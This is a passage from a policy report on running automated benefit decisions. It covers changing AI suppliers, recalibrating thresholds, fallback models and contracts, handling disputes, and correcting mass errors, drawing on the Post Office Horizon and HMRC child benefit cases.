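*Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (McCann, 2026) reports that the models returned with new safeguards and access changes, and that the cloud hosts were to restore them later than Anthropic's own services. A returning model may therefore be a changed version, and the agency should test it again before using it.

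Other restrictions in 2026 gave more warning or did less damage:

- The US government put Anthropic on a supply-chain blacklist that was due to take effect later in the year, after a dispute over military uses of its models. This might force some government suppliers to give up every Anthropic model, but they had months to prepare.
- Anthropic planned to move Fable 5 from ordinary subscriptions to paid credits a week after the model's return. After complaints, it postponed the change to 12 July, according to Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026). This was the company's own decision about access, not a safety or legal order.
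- In September, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, as CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reports. Nobody lost a model they were using, but a customer who had ended a contract in expectation of the new one would have been stuck.

### Why the old threshold doesn't fit the new model

The agency's case threshold of 6% works only because its current model is calibrated. Another model's stated 6% can mean something else, even if that model makes just as many mistakes and ranks claims in the same order of risk:

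| Model | True chance of error at a stated 6% | Flags a day | Wrong outputs flagged | Wrong outputs not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 6% | 248 | 56 | 24 |
| Overconfident replacement | 12% | 120 | 45 | 35 |
| Underconfident replacement | 3% | 500 | 66 | 14 |

The underconfident model is an obvious problem because it flags 200 more claims a day than officers can review. The overconfident model lets 11 more wrong decisions a day reach claimants, but officers get half as many flags and a larger share of them are right, so someone who watched only the workload would conclude that the switch had gone well.

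### Switching models step by step

1. **Keep a stored set of decided claims.** The last ten weekly audits provide 2,000 claims with settled answers. The agency should keep the original documents too, on its own computers, and replace the oldest 200 each week so that the set reflects current payslips and rules.

2. **Run the replacement on the same claims.** Suppose the current model gets 80 wrong and the replacement 100, and 50 of these are the same claims. Then 30 claims defeat only the current model and 50 defeat only the replacement. If the models were equally good, a gap that large would occur about one time in 30, so the replacement is probably worse. Treating the totals of 80 and 100 as results from separate samples would hide this, since chance would produce such a gap about one time in eight. The 50 shared errors are a warning that both models may misread the same documents.

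3. **Set new thresholds.** The agency can use 1,000 of the claims to find out what the replacement's scores mean and the other 1,000 to check the result. This gives only a rough threshold. If 80 of the claims have scores near the cut-off and five are wrong, the true error rate there could be anywhere from 3% to 14%. Until it has more results, the agency should have officers review the 220 riskiest claims each day, which requires only that the scores rank claims correctly.

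4. **Add extra review.** The 220 reviews leave 80 a day for the audit. That is enough for the 400 a week that Section 8 recommends for the first month after a restart, and the agency should do the same after a switch.

5. **Don't switch back too soon.** In another incident, OpenAI restored its services at 2:50 a.m., and they failed again at 4:24. The agency should wait until the original model has run without trouble for a day, then test it on the stored claims.

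The agency should do the comparison run, which takes most of a working day, before it needs the replacement. It should repeat the run whenever either supplier changes its model, and at least once a year. It should also send the replacement a few claims every day, and hold the outputs, to check that the account and passwords still work. Thoughtworks warns that keeping tests for several models adds complexity, but the alternative for the example agency is a 26-day wait.

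### A cheap model that is always available

Suppose the agency could run a small model on its own computers. No supplier could withdraw it, but it would get 10% of claims wrong instead of 4%.

Deciding all 2,000 claims without review would produce 200 wrong decisions a day, at a cost of 40,000 units. Making everyone wait a day costs 8,000 units, so waiting is clearly better for a short outage.

The fallback in Section 7 leaves 500 first-time claims waiting each day. During a long withdrawal, the agency can use the small model only to grant the claims it is most confident about, and leave the rest in the queue. If the model grants 200 and 10% of those grants are wrong, the 20 wrong payments cost 2,000 units. The 180 correct grants save 900 units for each day those people would have waited. This is worthwhile when the wait would otherwise be longer than about two days.

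The small model shouldn't refuse any claims. If a fifth of its refusals were wrong, each refusal would do 80 units of harm on average, while leaving a claim in the queue does 1 unit a day.

Managers may keep using the small model after the better one returns, because it costs less. Without review, its 120 extra errors a day would do 24,000 units of harm, equal to the cost of 2,400 reviews. Permission to use the small model should therefore expire on a fixed date unless the senior official renews it. On ordinary days, the small model can serve as the second model in the disagreement check from Section 2.

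### What staff do when their tool stops

When an organisation doesn't provide a fallback, some staff find their own. ITPro's *Looking for workarounds* reports on an outage of Microsoft 365, which includes the AI assistant Copilot. According to an analysis by CultureAI, one Copilot user in 11 switched to another AI tool. Of those who switched, 40% used free accounts or tools that needed no account, and a third of these entered personal or sensitive business data. At those rates, in an organisation with 1,000 Copilot users, about 91 would switch and about 12 would enter such data. Harmonic Security found that the number of Copilot users visiting free AI tools rose by 120%.

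This research comes from two vendors with a commercial interest in the problem, and the article gives neither sample sizes nor methods, so the percentages are rough at best. The behaviour is still easy to believe, because an officer with 15 claims to decide and no working software might well paste a payslip into a free chatbot.

This would be a privacy breach and could also lead to wrong decisions. Nobody has tested the chatbot on claims, and it has no case threshold. The agency's records wouldn't show that an officer had used it, so staff couldn't list the affected claims if its answers turned out to be wrong.

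Security specialists quoted by ITPro recommend approving an alternative tool in advance and telling staff about it. A ban alone leaves staff with the same deadline and no tool. During the September outages, Duke University's *AI* (2026) told users which services had failed, that the fault wasn't specific to the university and that there was no estimated repair time. A message to benefits officers should also say which tool or manual procedure to use, and that they must not put claimants' documents into any other tool.

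### What the contract should secure

A contract can't prevent an outage or overrule a government, but it can determine how soon the agency finds out and how easily it can leave. The example agency should ask for the following:

- **Notice.** The supplier should announce a retirement or a new version at least three months ahead, which leaves time for the comparison run and a month of extra review. For a sudden withdrawal, it should telephone the person on duty immediately. The June order arrived on a Friday evening, and an email might have gone unread until Monday.
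- **Version control.** The supplier shouldn't change the model behind the agency's account without consent, and the old version should stay available while the agency tests the new one. Each output should carry the version number.
- **Data terms that cover every model.** When Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it began keeping user data for those models for 30 days, although several business customers had agreements under which it would keep none, according to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026). An upgrade shouldn't weaken the agency's data protection.
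- **Access to records.** The agency should hold its own copy of every input, output, score and version number, and the supplier should explain the cause of each serious incident. It should also say which companies host the model. Without that, the agency can't tell whether its two suppliers share a data centre.
- **Exit.** The agency should be able to end the contract without a penalty after a long suspension or an unacceptable change, take its data with it and have the supplier delete the rest.

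An exit clause may be worthless if the supplier collapses. IT Brew's *What can IT pros do if an AI vendor disappears?* describes a chatbot that the Los Angeles school district introduced in March 2024. By July, the company that built it, AllHere Education, had furloughed most of its staff, and the chatbot was off. The company later collapsed. An agency in that position has nobody to enforce the contract against, so it needs to already hold its stored claims, its records and a tested replacement.

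## Disputed outputs and correcting past decisions

When someone disputes a decision, the example agency needs the same records that let it change suppliers. A disputed output may prove right or wrong once someone examines the evidence, whereas a known error is an output the agency has already found to be wrong. Someone has to raise a dispute, but the agency should correct a known error even if the person affected never notices.

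### From challenge to decision

In Section 2, the software read a man's monthly pay of 900 as weekly pay, estimated a 1% chance of error and refused his claim without a review. His dispute should go through six steps:

1. **Receive it.** He rings and says that he earns 900 a month. That is enough to open a dispute, and he shouldn't need a form. The officer logs the date, the decision, the software version and the complaint in his own words. The Commonwealth Ombudsman adds that agencies should consider letting people dispute data that came from a third party, such as an employer.
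2. **Decide whether the decision stands in the meantime.** The next subsection covers this.
3. **Have someone else look at the evidence.** The reviewer shouldn't see the output, given how readily people accept a system's wrong answers. The reviewer also has to open the payslip itself, because the figure on the screen is part of what the man is disputing.
4. **Decide.** The question is what the agency would have decided if the software had never processed the claim.
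5. **Explain.** The Ombudsman says a printout of the outcome isn't enough. A statement of reasons should give the decision, the findings of fact and the evidence for them, the legal power, and the ways to appeal.
6. **Record the result and its cause.** The officer also corrects the stored income, or the software will refuse him again next month.

If officers miss a fifth of flagged errors, 35 wrong outputs take effect each day, perhaps 18 of them refusals. If 30% of the people wrongly refused and 5% of the roughly 380 people rightly refused dispute the decision, the agency gets about 24 disputes a day, of which five are justified. Officers have time for only 12 extra reviews, so they would have to skip 12 flagged claims to review every dispute. This is worthwhile because about 20% of disputed refusals are wrong, compared with 7% of the least risky flagged claims.

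### Whether the decision stands in the meantime

Suspending a refusal does not help a new claimant like this man, since he has no payment to continue. The agency can only decide quickly or make an interim payment. If a debt is disputed, the agency should stop collecting it, because it can resume later if it turns out to be right.

Cancellations, which end a payment that someone already receives, are harder cases and make up about 60 of the agency's 400 daily refusals. The agency loses 100 units on a month's wrong payment, or about 5 units per working day. Stopping the payment does 20 units of harm a day to a person who qualifies and has no other money. Continuing to pay during a dispute is worthwhile if more than 20% of these disputes are justified (5 / (5 + 20)). If stopping the payment would do only 5 units of harm a day, the threshold is 50%.

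Suppose ten people a day with no other money dispute the cancellation of their payments, and three of them are right. If wrongly stopping a payment counts as a loss of 20 units and wrongly continuing one counts as 5, then stopping all ten payments loses 60 units a day (3 × 20) and continuing them loses 35 (7 × 5), so the agency should continue them.

Continuing payments during a dispute could encourage people to dispute correct decisions, because a phone call would be enough to keep the money coming. Most of the 60 people a day who lose a payment have lost it correctly. If unjustified disputes rose from seven a day to more than 12, continuing every disputed payment would cost more than stopping them all.

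Deciding disputes quickly is a better way to discourage unjustified ones than making them difficult to file, because long forms also deter people who are right. A person who files an unjustified dispute gains the money paid until the decision, which is a tenth of a month's payment if the decision takes two working days and a month and a half's if it takes 30. The agency should therefore continue payments automatically for people with no other money and aim to decide those disputes within two days. Other people could keep their payment if they name a specific fact that nobody has checked. A second dispute on the same ground shouldn't continue the payment again.

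### Rights to contest a decision

In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows exceptions where the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. A bank that refuses loans automatically has these duties. A benefits agency usually relies on a law instead. Article 22 requires only that this law contain suitable safeguards, so the claimant's rights depend on its provisions.

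The EU's Court of Justice widened the scope of Article 22 of the GDPR in 2023, when it ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting the article as a list of situations in which organisations may fully automate decisions.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. Organisations may fully automate most significant decisions, with tighter limits on those that use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. A decision counts as solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement", so an officer's cursory approval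 shouldn't remove these rights.

The 2023 text of Canada's directive on automated decisions requires federal departments to tell people about any available options for challenging a decision, but it creates no new way to appeal. The directive also covers partly automated decisions, which the European and British rights mostly leave out.

None of these rules expressly requires payments to continue while a person contests a decision. They also allow disputes over how automated a decision was, which a claimant cannot judge. The example agency can avoid these disputes by offering everyone the same review.

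### Horizon and the burden of proof

The British Post Office put the burden of proof on people who disputed its accounting software, Horizon. Made by Fujitsu and used in branches from 1999, Horizon calculated how much cash each branch should hold. If a branch held less, Horizon reported a shortfall, and the Post Office expected the subpostmaster, the self-employed person who ran the branch, to repay it. Faults in Horizon caused it to report shortfalls when no money was missing.

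Subpostmasters had no proper way to dispute a shortfall. In a 2019 judgment on their contracts, the High Court described how the software let them pay the amount or move it to a central account but not mark it as disputed, so they had to ring a helpline. Many have since said that helpline staff told them nobody else had the problem.

Subpostmasters' contracts made them liable for losses they caused through carelessness or error. To show that they hadn't caused a loss, they needed transaction data and fault records held by the Post Office and Fujitsu. The Post Office's main evidence that any money was missing was often the disputed Horizon figure itself.

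Criminal courts similarly presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, as the UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains. Until its repeal took effect in 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 made computer records inadmissible unless the prosecution could show that the computer was working properly. Prosecutions could fail on this technical point alone, and the Post Office wanted the rule changed, according to the Law Gazette. The Law Commission recommended repeal in 1997. Mayer Brown (2025) points out that civil law lost its equivalent of section 69 in 1995 but never gained such a presumption.

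The prosecution still had to prove guilt, but the defendant had to produce some evidence that Horizon was faulty. Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* objects that anyone without access to the system is unlikely to be able to get such evidence. According to Mayer Brown, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 in the previous 11 years.

The Post Office hired the forensic investigators Second Sight for an independent review of the disputes and set up a mediation scheme, but by 2015 it had dismissed the firm and was closing the scheme. It then spent more than £100 million of public money fighting subpostmasters in the High Court, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*.

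The government accepts that the affair proved the presumption flawed, as the UK government's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* puts it, but reform has been slow:

- In January 2025, the government asked for evidence on changing the law.
- In February 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to restore section 69, which Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) reproduces.
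- In the debate on 10 March, a peer who had met the minister said she seemed determined to use court procedure rules instead of legislation, according to Parallel Parliament.
- In May, the committee that writes those rules had an item on its agenda about encouraging compliance with existing conditions for computer evidence (Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) lists it under hearsay).
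- The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026) mostly took effect on 5 October and didn't change the part on hearsay.

The presumption therefore still seems to be in place. There is a good argument for keeping some version of it, since almost every prosecution now uses computer records and few people dispute most of them. Requiring proof that every phone and till was working would waste a great deal of court time. But that argument applies only to undisputed records. Once a defendant challenges a record for a specific reason, the organisation that runs the system can check its fault logs far more easily than the defendant can. In the March debate, Baroness Kidron asked how someone could make their case without proper access to the system, according to Parallel Parliament.

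A benefits agency can adopt the rule that, in a dispute, its software's output never counts as evidence that the output is correct. The agency has to point to a document or to a record from a separate source.

### Child benefit and the travel records

In 2025 HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK's tax authority, stopped child benefit for thousands of families because travel records suggested they had left the country. The National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, describes what went wrong in *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026).

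HMRC pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. People who move abroad usually lose their entitlement, but many don't tell HMRC. The Home Office matched benefit records against its travel data to find claimants who seemed to have been away for more than 12 weeks. The travel data record planned trips, so they can include trips that passengers cancelled. The Home Office warned HMRC that the data were only a starting point for enquiries.

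HMRC stopped each payment as soon as it opened an enquiry, then asked the claimant to prove that they lived in the UK. In the 2024 pilot, experienced staff first checked tax records for signs of a continuing job in the UK, which removed 12% of the matches. Those staff weren't available when HMRC expanded the scheme in August 2025, so it used temporary staff. It considered the check too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the enquiry.

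| | Pilot, 2024 | Expansion, August to October 2025 | Restart, from March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enquiries | 3,656 | 23,794 | 50 a week at first |
| Check for a UK job | Before the enquiry | At the end | Before the enquiry |
| Travel data | Flights in the last 12 months | Flights in the last five years | Flights, ferries and trains |
| Payment | Stops at once | Stops at once | Continues for a month while the claimant replies |
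| Letter | Six pages | 14 pages and over 70 questions for travellers to most European countries | Simpler forms, with online evidence |

HMRC hadn't planned the switch to five years of data and discovered it only after the expansion had begun. Operational staff agreed the other two changes at a workshop in May 2025. No senior official was responsible for the whole scheme.

The most recent official count comes from a letter to Parliament by HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026). By 27 July 2026, HMRC had confirmed that about 14,400 of the people it had investigated were eligible, or 61% of closed cases, and had found about 9,300 ineligible. Around 100 enquiries were still open. HMRC had stopped payments to the eligible people, and it apologised and paid them the missing money.

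Earlier figures varied widely. HMRC told a parliamentary committee in November 2025 that it had restored more than 3,600 payments. A minister's written answer, reported in The Detail's *'Deeply troubling'*, put the number of eligible people at 14,994 at the end of that month. In January the figure was about 17,000, according to PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026). The letter's table gives only 10,800 for November and 13,100 for January. HMRC may have counted some restored payments as confirmed cases before finishing its enquiries.

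The final figure could still be too low, because HMRC assumed that people who didn't reply had left the country. It had 5,600 such cases open in January, and the number of people it had found ineligible rose from 1,000 in December to 9,600 in February. Many of them probably had moved abroad and so didn't answer a letter, but someone who had moved house within the UK might not have answered either. HMRC has since reversed some of these decisions on request.

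HMRC reacted within two to four weeks of problems emerging. It stopped opening enquiries at the end of October, ran a simpler version of the job check on suspended claims, and restored some payments automatically. It also let people confirm their eligibility by telephone and gave them four more weeks to reply.

### What the number of disputes reveals

HMRC told the National Audit Office that complaints and compensation had remained low. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in total to 51 people, or one in 280 of those it had wrongly suspended. The low number of complaints is weak evidence of accuracy, since most of the suspensions affected eligible people. Claimants objected in more than 22,500 telephone calls, and an agency that counts only formal complaints or appeals will miss most of these objections.

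An agency can estimate its errors from successful disputes only if it knows how many wronged people come forward:

wrong refusals = successful disputes / share of wronged people who dispute

Five successful disputes a day mean five wrong refusals a day if everyone wrongly refused disputes the decision, about 17 if 30% do, and 100 if 5% do. The share who dispute is hard to measure, and it is lowest among people who don't understand the refusal letter or are too ill or tired to argue. The agency should treat the number of successful disputes as a minimum and use its audits to estimate how many wrong refusals go undisputed.

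Clusters of successful disputes are more useful, and the agency could find them by sorting the disputes into 20 groups by cause, region or type of income. If each group averages one every two weeks, chance alone will produce four or more in a week about once in 570 weeks for any one group, or about once in 29 weeks across all 20. The agency should look for a common cause when a group has four or more in a week, or after a single successful dispute if the reviewer finds that a rule misstates the law.

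Both British cases had such clusters. HMRC opened enquiries on 826 people in Northern Ireland, and 744 (90%) were eligible. Some had flown out from Northern Ireland, returned through Dublin and crossed the land border, so the data did not record their return. Grouping the first few dozen successful replies by region would probably have exposed this. At the Post Office, each shortfall looked like one person's carelessness or theft, although Computer Weekly had published seven subpostmasters' stories together as early as 2009.

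### Finding and correcting every affected decision

Once a dispute or an audit exposes a fault, the agency has to find everyone affected by the fault, including people who never complained. The Commonwealth Ombudsman wants agencies to make a plan before launch, and that plan should include a range of remedies, such as suspending the decisions' effects, remaking the decisions one by one, or waiving debts on a large scale.

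Staff use the logs to find the wrong decisions. Suppose one employer's new payslips led to 80 wrong refusals a day for 11.5 working days before the audit alarm went off, or 920 in total. If each record shows the software version, the rule and the source document, staff can list every refusal based on those payslips. The list might have 1,000 names, including 80 people who would have been refused anyway. Without those details, the agency would have to check all 5,520 refusals from that period to find the 920 caused by the payslips.

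Officers can test whether the list is complete by checking 300 random refusals from the same period that aren't on it. If none has the fault, the agency can be about 95% confident that the fault affects fewer than 1% of the other 4,520 refusals, or at most 45 people.

The agency should then restore cancelled payments and stop debt collection and penalties before anyone re-decides a case. After that, it can re-decide each claim or reverse all the decisions at once. Reversing a refusal costs 100 units if the person doesn't qualify. Re-deciding costs 10 units for the review, plus 5 for each day that a person who qualifies has to wait, leaving aside reviewers' mistakes.

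| Share of the list who qualify | Cost per person of reversing all | Cost per person of re-deciding after t days | Reversing all is cheaper if the wait exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92% (the payslip list) | 8 | 10 + 4.6t | 0 days |
| 50% | 50 | 10 + 2.5t | 16 days |
| 20% (every refusal) | 80 | 10 + t | 70 days |

The agency should therefore pay everyone on the payslip list immediately. If it had only the list of 5,520 and borrowed enough staff to re-decide 100 claims a day, the average wait would be about 28 days, and deciding each claim individually would be better. The agency should correct errors in bulk only in the claimants' favour. It should never refuse people or create debts in bulk, since that would repeat the original problem.

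HMRC combined the two methods, using a simplified job check to restore payments in bulk where tax records supported the claim and having staff handle the rest. By mid-November, about 40% of eligible claimants had their money back automatically. HMRC couldn't tell the auditors how long reinstatement took on average, so any agency that copies the method should also record the dates.

Australia has been slow to correct the decisions of its job-seeker system, which kept cancelling payments after the law changed. Seventeen months after the employment department (DEWR) paused the cancellations, it had recommended compensation for only about two-thirds of the people affected. In August 2025, the Commonwealth Ombudsman had recommended that DEWR and Services Australia write a plan for identifying errors, assessing their scale and correcting them promptly (Recommendation 6). He suggested that the plan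 include large-scale remedies as well as case-by-case ones, to simplify the process for the agencies and the people affected. With a plan written when the system started in 2018, the agencies could have had that choice from the beginning.

Restoring a payment may not repair all the harm, because people may have borrowed money or fallen behind with rent. Requiring proof of each loss puts the burden back on them. HMRC paid compensation only to those who could show financial loss or distress. A fixed sum for everyone on the list, with more for those who can show a larger loss, would reach more people.

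Delay also reduces what a remedy can achieve. By 30 September 2026, the government had paid more than £1.7 billion to 14,000 people affected by Horizon, an average of about £121,000 each, according to Lloyd's *Post Office scandal*. Postmasters whom the Post Office wrongly prosecuted have until July 2027 to apply. Others suffered losses under Capture, an earlier Post Office program, and the first appeal against a Capture conviction concerns a woman who has since died. In the Lords debate, Lord Beamish said her elderly husband now faced another fight because the Post Office was opposing the appeal.

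### Conditions for a restart

In Recommendation 1 of the report, the Ombudsman said DEWR should not resume the cancellations until its secretary was satisfied that the department had corrected the errors it had found and had policies, processes and systems that would keep cancellations within the law. This is a better test than a working software fix, because the original fault was a missing human decision, which the software tests did not cover.

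The example agency should require the following before it restarts:

- Staff have found the cause, and the repaired system has passed the three tests in Section 8.
- A lawyer has compared the rules and the letters with the current law.
- The list of affected people is complete, and none of them is still losing money because of the fault. Compensation can follow later.
- The agency has fixed whatever made disputes difficult, such as a long form or a payment that stopped before anyone asked a question.
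- Restarted decisions begin at a low volume, and the agency has written down what would justify raising it or stopping again.

HMRC's restart met several of these conditions. HMRC reinstated the job check, excluded people in Northern Ireland who travel to Ireland, and gave claimants a month to reply before it stopped their payments. It also limited new enquiries to 50 a week, later 100, and phoned some claimants afterwards to ask about the process.

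The evidence for expanding again is weaker. By 27 July, HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries and closed about 650, finding the claimant ineligible in almost half of the closed ones. It then moved the scheme into normal operation. Early results can mislead because HMRC first closes the cases of people who reply. During the 2025 expansion, the ineligible share of closed cases rose from 8% in December to 41% in February, after HMRC had closed the cases of people who never replied. The share will probably rise in the new enquiries too, and HMRC should find out how many of the claimants who never reply still live in the UK.

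HMRC also proposes to extend the period over which it looks for absences, because it expects to save less than the £350 million it had forecast. It promises safeguards, such as not investigating absences from before the benefit began. The 2025 expansion went wrong after HMRC lengthened the search period, though leaving out the job check probably did more harm. HMRC should therefore treat the longer period as a new system and test it on a few hundred claims before stopping anyone's payments.
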